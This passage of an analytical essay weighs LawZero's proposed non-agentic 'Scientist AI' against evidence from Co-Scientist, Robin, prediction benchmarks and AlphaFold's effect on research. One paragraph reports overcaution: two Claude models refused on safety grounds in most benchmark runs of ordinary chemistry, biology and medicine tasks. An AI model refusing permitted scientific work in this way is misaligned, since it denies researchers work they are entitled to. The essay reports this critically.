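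Few molecules proposed by GFlowNets appear to have been tested in a laboratory, so the evidence that the networks find varied solutions comes mostly from computer simulations. Theories are also harder to search than proteins. A short protein can be written as a string of letters from a twenty-letter alphabet, and a classifier can score it almost instantly. To score a theory written in sentences, a Scientist AI would have to judge how well the theory explains the whole dataset.

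### Co-Scientist

Language-model systems have been tested more in the laboratory. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two of them, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Both are agentic, as Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out, so they are better evidence about whether AI can produce hypotheses worth testing than about whether LawZero's non-agentic approach can.

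Co-Scientist runs several copies of Google's Gemini model under different instructions. Some write hypotheses, some check them for flaws against the literature, and others rewrite the most promising. Another copy stages debates between pairs of hypotheses, and the results are used to give each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. No part of the system calculates a posterior probability. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that is closer to a Scientist AI because it combines a language model with Bayesian experimental design. The paper notes that in the other systems, the language model both proposes the ideas and judges them.

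*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer the system ran, the higher its output's ratings rose, on average over 203 research goals. That is encouraging, but the ratings come from the system's own tournament. On 11 of the goals, biomedical experts also ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. The average across all four systems must be 2.5, so the experts' preference for Co-Scientist was slight. Gottweis and colleagues consider these evaluations too small for reliable conclusions.

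The laboratory work is more informative. The researchers first had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for possible new uses against 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, they showed its 30 top-ranked suggestions to oncologists, who picked five to test on cells. Three inhibited the cells. The most potent was binimetinib, which doctors had already given to leukaemia patients in a trial, with limited success. Co-Scientist's new contribution was to suggest using it earlier in treatment.

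For a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The usual measure is the concentration that halves the cells' viability, so lower is better:

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |
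| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, which might leave room for a safe dose. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed more of the drug than the control cells, so for those types of the disease, a dose that hurt the cancer would presumably hurt other cells first. The idea was also only partly new, because other researchers had already studied KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, though not with this drug.

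The researchers also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed, with similar results. In one cell line the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in another some of them interfered with each other. A separate group looked for ways to treat liver scarring. Experts chose three of the system's top-ranked targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

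Excluding the combinations, six of eleven proposals had the hoped-for effect. Drugs picked at random would probably have done much worse. The fairer comparison is with drugs the oncologists would have picked without Co-Scientist, but the leukaemia tests didn't include that comparison. Experts also chose which proposals to test, so they deserve part of the credit for the hit rate.

### Robin

Robin covers more of the research cycle, because it also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest the next experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One of its agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease. Robin selected phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested looking for drugs that increase it.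 After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 candidate drugs.

People tested the top five drugs, according to the preprint, although *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as ten. The successful compound in this round was Y-27632. Robin then suggested an experiment to see which genes the compound affects. It also suggested a second set of drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

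Robin's analysis in the preprint found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the lab in the loop* gives a later figure from Robin of 1.89-fold. The drug seems to work in cells by any of these figures, but a system that updated its theories using the first figure would have become far too confident in them. The 2026 design counts executed computations as facts, so a Scientist AI would need some protection against the same mistake.

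The hypothesis was a modest step. When Ghareeb and colleagues examined why Robin had suggested Y-27632, they found that the papers it had read included one showing that the compound improves phagocytosis in these same cells. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme. As far as they know, nobody had proposed such drugs for the dry form of the disease on this basis, though others had suggested them for the wet form. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse conceded that it was not yet a "move 37", a reference to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no expert had expected.

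The claims became more careful in the paper's second version. Ghareeb and colleagues wrote of "a novel treatment" in the preprint and "promising therapeutic candidates" in the *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) reproduces. The later version also contains a more adventurous proposal to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental drug, KL001. Rodriques and colleagues believe nobody had proposed this mechanism before.

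Ars Technica called the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin "largely straightforward", because most took the form "this drug will work for that disease". A Scientist AI that did only this would still be useful. Ghareeb and colleagues point out that doctors began using ketamine for a new purpose 22 years after the key insight was published, and they give other examples with delays of 5 to 13 years. Newer models would probably do better than the ones behind both systems, which were old by late 2026. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

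### The superbug question

Co-Scientist's most famous case involves an explanation rather than a drug. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that these pieces of DNA can build heads but not tails. Yet they turn up in several species of bacteria.

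Penadés and his colleagues had worked out why over several years of experiments, but had not published the answer when they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA borrows tails from many kinds of phage, as their experiments had shown. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that some of Co-Scientist's other leading hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

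Much of the answer was already in the literature. Co-Scientist had the team's 2023 paper on how this DNA takes phage tails. At the time, the researchers believed that the DNA could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that everything needed for the answer was in print, though in separate pieces. The remaining step was to combine them and drop the assumption that the tails had to come from a phage in the same cell.

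That step was worth taking, and good scientists had missed it for a while. But comparing two days with several years is misleading, because most of those years presumably went on experiments that Co-Scientist did not do. The test also covered only one question, chosen by people who knew the answer, so we can't infer from it how often the system would be right.

Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. A Scientist AI could avoid that limitation by design. Its dataset would record the assumption as something the researchers believed in 2023, so the Predictor could still give a high probability to a theory that contradicts it. This is perhaps the best argument in these cases for the proposed design, but it depends on the contextualization step, for which no algorithm exists yet.

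### When people carry out the ideas

A hypothesis that looks excellent can still fail when tested. The best evidence on whether AI can produce new hypotheses worth testing comes from research on language models, where an experiment needs only a computer. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers to write ideas or review them blind. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas.

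The same three researchers followed this up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas from the model and from experts to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a four-page paper on the result, which other experts then reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures.

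The final ranking is uncertain because there were only 43 projects, and the model dates from 2024. The larger fall is the more reliable finding, and it means that reviewers who only read ideas tend to overrate a model's ideas. Software that ranks ideas by debating them may do the same. A Predictor that could foresee which ideas would hold up when carried out would remove much of this problem, so the quality of its predictions matters as much as the supply of hypotheses.

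In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the model wrote on a topic were distinct. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), by Si and a larger team, reported a similar lack of variety in a system where software carried out the model's ideas and returned the results to it. Repeatedly improving on the best ideas worked well, and cut the time for one training task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Reinforcement learning on the same results improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the model converged on simple ideas. This fits the claim by Bengio's group that maximising a reward narrows a search. It doesn't show that a GFlowNet would have found better ideas, which nobody seems to have tried in this setting.

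Software can carry out such ideas because they are about software. In mathematics and programming, as Zitnik points out, checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, so systems can generate huge numbers of them and keep the few that work. In biomedicine, every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

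### Theories nobody has thought of

The cases so far involve combining known things. A deeper objection, which philosophers have raised against Bayesian accounts of science, is that Bayes' rule only moves probability between theories that somebody has already proposed. In the example of the three towns, another possible explanation is that a dairy delivered bad milk to all of them. If this were as likely beforehand as a contaminated reservoir and explained the outbreaks equally well, including it would lower the reservoir's probability from 63% to 39%. Until somebody thinks of the milk, the calculation gives 63%, with no sign that an explanation is missing.

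One could reserve some probability for "none of the above", but that statement makes no predictions, so there is no principled way to calculate its likelihood. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman distinguished mild scientific revolutions, in which scientists notice a theory they could have stated all along, from radical ones, in which the range of possible theories itself changes. He argued that both require scientists to reassign their probabilities in a way that Bayes' rule does not provide for.

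Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, made the historical case for what he called the problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He examined nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive cells, which then shape the child. According to Stanford, it did not occur to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. The evidence of the time supported that idea as well as Darwin's. Stanford concludes that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives, so they are probably missing some today.

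This would be a severe problem if a Scientist AI had to choose from a fixed list of theories, but it would have a language instead. Language is compositional, meaning that people can build endless new sentences from familiar words, and the meaning of each follows from its parts. Darwin had all the words needed for the theory he missed, so a generator that composes statements could reach it, and the brevity prior would already have given it some probability. Bengio and colleagues make the related argument that a system using one language for observations and hypotheses can understand questions unlike any in its training data.

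In principle, this is a good reply to the mild kind of revolution, but the generator still has to find the right sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 strings of twenty words, and no computer could sample more than a tiny fraction of them. The Explainer would have to learn which strings are likely to express good theories, and most of the theories in its training data would be ones people had already thought of. Whether that skill extends to theories unlike any of these is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues treat the generalisation of factual language to new domains as a premise that still has to be validated.

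Radical revolutions are harder still, because they introduce concepts for which no word exists. The system could define a new concept using old words, but the definition makes the theory longer. If it adds 100 bits, the prior probability falls by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Only 100 independent observations are needed to offset this penalty if each is twice as probable under the new theory as under its rival. But those observations can't count in the theory's favour until the generator proposes it, and a generator that favours short theories will rarely propose one this long.

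Human scientists also overlook alternative theories, and Stanford's evidence is entirely about them. A Scientist AI would be an improvement if it overlooked fewer, and it could consider far more candidates than any research group. But it would learn largely from what those scientists wrote, and could inherit their blind spots. Gottweis and colleagues worry that AI systems might make research directions more alike. If thousands of laboratories took their hypotheses from the same Scientist AI, they could all overlook a theory that a rival group today might find by chance.

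## How well can today's systems predict results and choose tests?

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has to choose which ones to test. Bengio's group hopes that a Scientist AI would help by predicting each test's result and giving a probability for that prediction. If the probabilities are reliable, the laboratory can skip a test whose result is nearly certain and repeat one whose result contradicts a high-probability prediction.

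### What a reliable forecast is worth

Suppose a factory has 100 new glues and wants to know which ones hold under water. A Predictor gives 20 of them a 90% chance of holding and the other 80 a 5% chance. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out true. In that case, about 18 glues in the first group and 4 in the second would hold. The factory could test only the first group and find about 18 of the 22 good glues with a fifth of the tests.

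Suppose the Predictor was overconfident, and 20% of the second group would have held. The factory would miss 16 good glues instead of 4, and nobody would notice because it never tested that group.

Besides being calibrated, a useful forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't, which statisticians call discrimination. A system that gave every glue a 22% chance would be perfectly calibrated in the first case, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the glues.

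Forecasts can also show which results to doubt. Suppose a glue is forecast to have a 5% chance of holding, and it passes a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such glues, 50 would hold, and 45 of those would pass the test. Another 95 would pass even though they wouldn't hold. A glue that passes therefore has a 45 in 140, or 32%, chance of holding, so the factory should repeat the test before using it.

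### Too little data or too little computation

A system can be uncertain because it lacks data or because it hasn't done enough computation. Nobody has the data to work out today whether it will rain in Montréal on a certain day next year. Uncertainty about arithmetic is of the second kind. Someone who glances at 7,919 × 6,841 might give a 60% chance that it is more than 54 million. More data wouldn't help, but a minute with a pencil would show that the product is 54,173,879.

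Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction for the Predictor. Once the prior and the data are fixed, so is the exact posterior. If that posterior gives a glue a 60% chance, only new data can change the figure. But the Predictor only approximates the posterior, and its approximation may leave uncertain whether the exact figure is 60% or 80%. One can ask it for the probability that the exact figure is between 55% and 65%, because that statement is either true or false. If the output is 70%, the remaining doubt comes from too little computation.

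Separating computational uncertainty from uncertainty due to missing data would be useful in a laboratory, because a longer calculation can reduce the former and is usually cheaper than the experiment needed to reduce the latter. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work, so for now the separation is only theoretical.

### Predicting results from a description

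Language models began to look promising at prediction in 2024, when Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested them on a neuroscience benchmark called BrainBench. The models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the original. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. But picking the true result from two options is much easier than predicting it from a description of the experiment.

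Some of the best results since then have come from social science. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of experimental effects, often more reliably than experts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. On studies it had not seen, the model matched the real spread of answers 26% better than before the training. This is close to what LawZero has in mind, because the model learned by fitting recorded data.

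The best evidence on calibration comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six language models predict the effects found in experiments from the experiments' plans. The results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the outcome between people. The median error was 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers. Most of the effects were small, so a guess of zero was often close, but Astra's average squared error was about half that of guessing zero.

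Each model also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the models, the result fell inside the range between 75% and 83% of the time, which is about as close to 80% as can be expected with 36 papers. The exception was GPT-5.1, at 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so the width of the range helped show which experiments were hardest to predict. Vivalt suggests that researchers focus on questions where the forecasts are most uncertain and the answer could change a decision.

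This is almost exactly the benefit that Bengio's group hopes for, and it came from ordinary language models. But the sample is selective. Of the 14,103 questions that could be drawn from the plans, 1,459 remained after matching and screening, and experiments with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Language models have also become good at forecasting world events. Vivalt cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which concluded that the models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

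### Predicting which ideas will work

A laboratory choosing between ideas mostly needs to know which will do better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for improving or worsening small machine-learning programs and had AI models carry them out. Five models then predicted the effect of each idea from its description and code. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half the variation in outcomes (R² of 0.49) and got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time.

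If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the gain over the average idea from a model's top-ranked idea is, on average, √R² times the gain from the best idea. For Opus, that is 70% of the best idea's gain. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can already help people decide which experiments to run first, but can't replace running them. Prediction quality varied a great deal between tasks, with Opus's predictions reaching an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

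Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus predicted about 1.2. This doesn't show that the models were too cautious, because a calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would also underestimate large changes, since it can't tell in advance which ideas will be the big successes. Calibration depends on how large the real change was, on average, for a given prediction. By that test, their figures imply that the predictions were somewhat too bold. When Opus predicted a change of 1, the real change averaged about 0.8 (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of the fitted line). For the weakest model, it averaged about 0.6.

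The models that wrote the ideas did not rate them more generously than the other models did, which is reassuring for any system that judges its own proposals, as Co-Scientist does.

### Predicting what happens in a wet laboratory

Results in chemistry and biology are harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language models on 405 questions about experimental outcomes, drawn from recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%.

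The experts' forecasts were still far more useful, because the experts could tell which ones to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict the outcome without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, whatever confidence they reported. They did better on the questions that the experts considered predictable, so some questions were easier for them, but their own ratings didn't reflect this. In the glue example, the same failure leads the factory to skip the wrong tests. The problem may be less severe now, because the newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are several generations behind those of late 2026.

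Sehwag and colleagues also tried giving the models background facts. Facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while facts the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. The Scientist AI's Explainer could have the same problem, because it would propose intermediate statements in much the same way. The Predictor might reduce this problem by giving each statement a probability instead of taking it as true.

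A newer and tougher test is *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents rank experiments by their measured outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. An agent has up to eight hours, a powerful graphics processor and access to the web. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the thirteen agent configurations averaged between 0.23 and 0.48. Tu and colleagues also used 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, whose results no agent could have looked up or memorised. On these, twelve of the thirteen configurations did significantly better than random.

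A score of 0.48 is useful because, by the bell-curve rule, the top-ranked candidate out of many would achieve roughly half of the best candidate's gain. The score probably understates how well the agents would do on an average question, because the experts who built the test avoided simple trends and chose tasks partly by how hard they were for GPT-6 Astra. But the agents only produced rankings, so the test can't show whether they would have known when to trust their rankings.

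The agents' rankings agreed with one another much more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33). The agents often assumed that an outcome would simply rise or fall with some property of the candidates, and they made the same wrong assumptions, so a laboratory that consulted five of them would get much less than five independent opinions. The agents' unsuccessful simulations tended to calculate something convenient that had little to do with the outcome.

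Astra also scored no better at its highest computing setting than at its medium one, though it typically took 4.8 times as long. One possible reason is that it lacked data, since reasoning alone can't reveal how an untested additive behaves in a battery. Tu and colleagues think poor judgment about what to calculate was a bigger reason.

Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused on safety grounds in most of their runs, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. A Scientist AI with an overcautious Guardrail could be just as unhelpful in the fields where people most want it.

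### Choosing what to measure

A Scientist AI would have to propose experiments as well as predict their results. In BoxingGym (2025), an early test of this ability, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues let language models choose experiments in simulated settings and scored the choices by expected information gain. GPT-4o did poorly at both choosing experiments and working out the model behind the data. Giving it an explicit statistical model did not reliably help.

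*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) sets a problem closer to real laboratory work. An agent receives a simulated plate of unknown material, the results of one experiment in which a heater warmed the plate, and a program that predicts how heat moves through such plates. It can design four more experiments. Then it has to report three properties of the plate, such as how easily heat flows through it, each with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the program leaves out some relevant physics, such as the effect of a glued joint in the plate, and nobody tells the agent.

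The scoring rewards honesty about uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, an agent's score is the width of its range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the truth, so lower is better. If the true value is 0.70, these ranges score as follows:

| Reported range | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | 8.66 |

An agent gets the best average score by reporting the range it is really 95% sure of. LawZero could presumably use a score like this on a fixed set of recorded results, since the score depends only on accuracy, not on how anyone used the forecast.

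The leading models did well when the program was sound, but most of them were confidently wrong when it lacked some physics. The next table shows how often their 95% ranges contained the true value in those 38 tasks, at each model's default setting and at the highest reasoning setting tested.

| Model | Default | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
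| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |

Astra and Fable succeeded mainly by choosing better experiments. In one practice task, a plate conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the program assumed that its conductivity was constant. The right answer was 0.70. Opus heated the plate strongly every time and reported 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added some experiments with gentle heating, in which the program's assumption was nearly true, and reported 0.70, with a range from 0.68 to 0.72.

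Choosing experiments by expected information gain could lead to the mistake Opus made, much as it did in the straight-line problem. In the flawed program, a stronger heater produces a larger signal against the same background noise, so the method would favour heating the plate as strongly as possible. It would rate a gentle experiment highly only if one of the theories it was comparing let conductivity change with temperature.

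An agent could predict a result correctly and still have the wrong theory. Weston and colleagues also asked each agent to predict a measurement that it wasn't allowed to make. In the tasks with missing physics, every current Claude model gave a range that contained the right answer every time, even the models that reported the wrong properties about half the time. A Predictor that forecasts experiments well could therefore still mislead scientists about why the results come out as they do. Even when Opus named the missing physics, its ranges for the properties missed the true values 23% of the time.

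Telling the agents to widen their ranges had no effect. Telling them to look for conditions in which the program was accurate brought their estimates closer to the truth, but they also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges contained the truth hardly more often. Much longer reasoning did help the three Claude 5.5 models, though Opus needed more than ten times as much text to get most of the improvement. This fits the idea of computational uncertainty, since the agent could already obtain the data it needed and had to work out how to use them. But length alone wasn't enough. Qwen3.8, an open-weight model, wrote about as much by default as Opus did at its highest setting, but its ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time.

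The results above concern one kind of measurement on simulated plates. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments on eight machine-learning problems. The model under test suggested experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments, a division of labour much like the one Bengio's group proposes. Human experts attempted the same problems with the same coding AI. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing for its experiments than the best expert on each problem, by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

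That is impressive, because the experts came from places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the model could not win by writing better code. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and most laboratories have slower feedback and results that are harder to check. The model was also pursuing a score over many rounds, so this is evidence about an agent's skill at choosing experiments. A Scientist AI would have to reach the same skill without that kind of practice.

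### Agents that ignore their own results

AI systems have done worse in other tests. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study of AI agents working on chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in a mystery solution. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues examined the agents' reasoning step by step in 619 tasks. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims without any support in 53%. They successfully used contrary evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

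Ignoring one piece of evidence in a long task may do little harm. The study also tested three language models without the specialised training in step-by-step reasoning that newer ones have. The 26% figure is harder to excuse, because a research cycle is useful only if the results of one round change what happens in the next.

Judging whole research plans also seems difficult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the paper estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and most models were statistically close to guessing.

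Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences are the only standard, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right. The question also suits a Scientist AI poorly. Bengio and colleagues say that a sentence such as "Red is the best color" has no truth value, and that the dataset should record it as somebody's preference. "This proposal is better" has the same problem. A laboratory would have to ask something more definite, such as whether the project will, within a year, produce a method that catches 90% of deceptive answers.

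### Would a Bayesian design do better?

Under Bayes' rule, every result counts, even if it contradicts a theory someone is attached to. Bengio and colleagues want a training objective that penalises any departure from the exact posterior, so a Predictor that ignored an inconvenient result would score worse. The usual training on human text and ratings can instead teach a model to sound confident. The agents' failures are therefore a good reason to try a Bayesian design.

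These results aren't evidence that a Scientist AI would work. Its Predictor would also be a neural network, and could learn a poor approximation of the posterior. BoxingGym gives a small reason for caution, since the statistical model did not reliably improve the performance of the agent that used it.

Ordinary systems have also improved a lot without any such design. Fable's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time in the heating problem, and Vivalt's forecasts were close to calibrated. These successes come from narrow areas, and the wet-laboratory rankings were mediocre and had no probabilities attached, so it is too early to conclude that the problem will disappear before LawZero finishes its alternative. But the Scientist AI will have to outperform systems that keep improving.

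### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the Predictor would be accurate. Its most useful part for a laboratory concerns unjustified confidence. Write Q for the Predictor's probability, P for the exact posterior, and ρ for a small number that sets how strict the test is. The Predictor fails on a question if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ

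When ρ is 0.1, the system fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of failures among the questions people will actually ask shrinks towards zero as training continues.

The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all of those questions, but whether they do is most of what one would want to know. It also gives no rate of convergence, so the share of questions with answers still far from the posterior could be large even after all the training that anyone can afford. The posterior can also be wrong when data are scarce, as they usually are in the newest areas of a field.

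Bengio and colleagues accept that their accuracy claims hold only with enough data and computation, and point out that this is standard in learning theory. For real systems they recommend safety margins. If the Predictor's error is at most δ, then

l + δ < Q < h − δ implies l < P < h

A laboratory that wants to be sure the posterior lies between two limits should require the Predictor's answer to be at least δ inside both limits. The system should abstain when the uncertainty is large and mistakes are dangerous.

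This reply is sensible for a Guardrail, where a false alarm often does little harm, but it is less reassuring for research. Suppose the glue factory is willing to skip any glue whose posterior is below 6%. The Predictor gives 80 glues a 5% chance, so without a margin the factory could skip all 80. If the Predictor might be off by two percentage points, the factory can skip only glues with a predicted chance below 4%. No glue has a predicted chance that low, so the factory has to test all 100.

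Someone also has to find out how large δ is, but they can't compare the Predictor's answers with the exact posterior, because nobody can calculate it for a realistic problem. They can instead check its forecasts against real results, as the studies above did for language models, though this works best for questions similar to those already tested. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a trained Predictor may remain overconfident on rare questions, and compare this to an established theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody has tried. Scientists seek out those conditions, so they would ask rare questions more often than most users.

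## How much have non-agentic tools sped up research so far?

Scientists have used tools that predict or recommend, but pursue no open-ended goals, for long enough that economists can measure the effects. Some studies measure how fast researchers work, some how much they produce, and some how much they discover, and these don't always increase together. For example, a historian with a scanner that reads old handwriting may get through each letter in half the time and publish twice as many transcripts without learning anything new about the people who wrote them.

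### AlphaFold and the laboratory

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand how the protein works. They can read the chain from DNA cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In about fifty years, researchers found the shapes of about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those whose chains they knew.

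Since 1994, a competition held every two years has compared predicted protein shapes with unpublished experimental ones. The judges treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. By July 2022, Google DeepMind had put predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. A biologist who needs a rough shape can now look it up, which makes this one task far faster.

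Hill and Stein counted the experimentally solved structures that researchers deposited in the public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and found that the rate hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the last deposits used data collected after the release, so most weren't left over from earlier work.

Biologists had good reasons to keep determining structures by experiment. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while an experiment can show the shape it takes when a drug is attached. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. Structural biologists may also just prefer to keep doing what they trained for.

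AlphaFold did change how researchers determine protein structures. In the most common type of experiment, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the resulting pattern. The reconstruction is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. For proteins with no known relative, just under half of the X-ray structures used this shortcut before AlphaFold's release, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. The new starting point was often a predicted shape. This stage became easier, but the number of finished structures barely changed, presumably because growing the crystals and collecting the data took as long as before.

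### Which proteins biologists study

AlphaFold's clearest effect is on the direction of research. Its predictions added little for proteins whose structures researchers had already solved. For the other 92% of the more than half a million important proteins in Hill and Stein's sample, the prediction was the first structure of the protein itself, although researchers had already solved the structure of a close relative for many of them. Hill and Stein compared research on the two groups before and after July 2021, excluding papers that report structures. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how papers are counted, and by 35% to 40% in 2024.

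One of those papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues, who study how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. They knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. Their discovery began with AlphaFold, which only predicts protein shapes. Its predictions drew their attention to Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, and suggested that it joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that binds to the egg. Their experiments supported the idea.

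The percentages are relative, though, so they measure shifts in what researchers studied better than changes in how much they produced. A relative rise of 25% could mean 25% more papers on the unsolved proteins, or the same number on those and 20% fewer on the rest. Even in the first case, total output would have grown by only about a tenth, because the unsolved proteins, though far more numerous, had previously attracted only about half of the research.

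Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to a protein, and over three years, tests of previously unsolved proteins did not increase relative to tests of other proteins. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep much of this work to themselves. But a plausible explanation is that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to justify the expense of testing thousands of molecules against it. A company first wants evidence that the protein matters in a disease, and that evidence comes from slow experiments on cells and animals.

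### What AlphaFold's users gained

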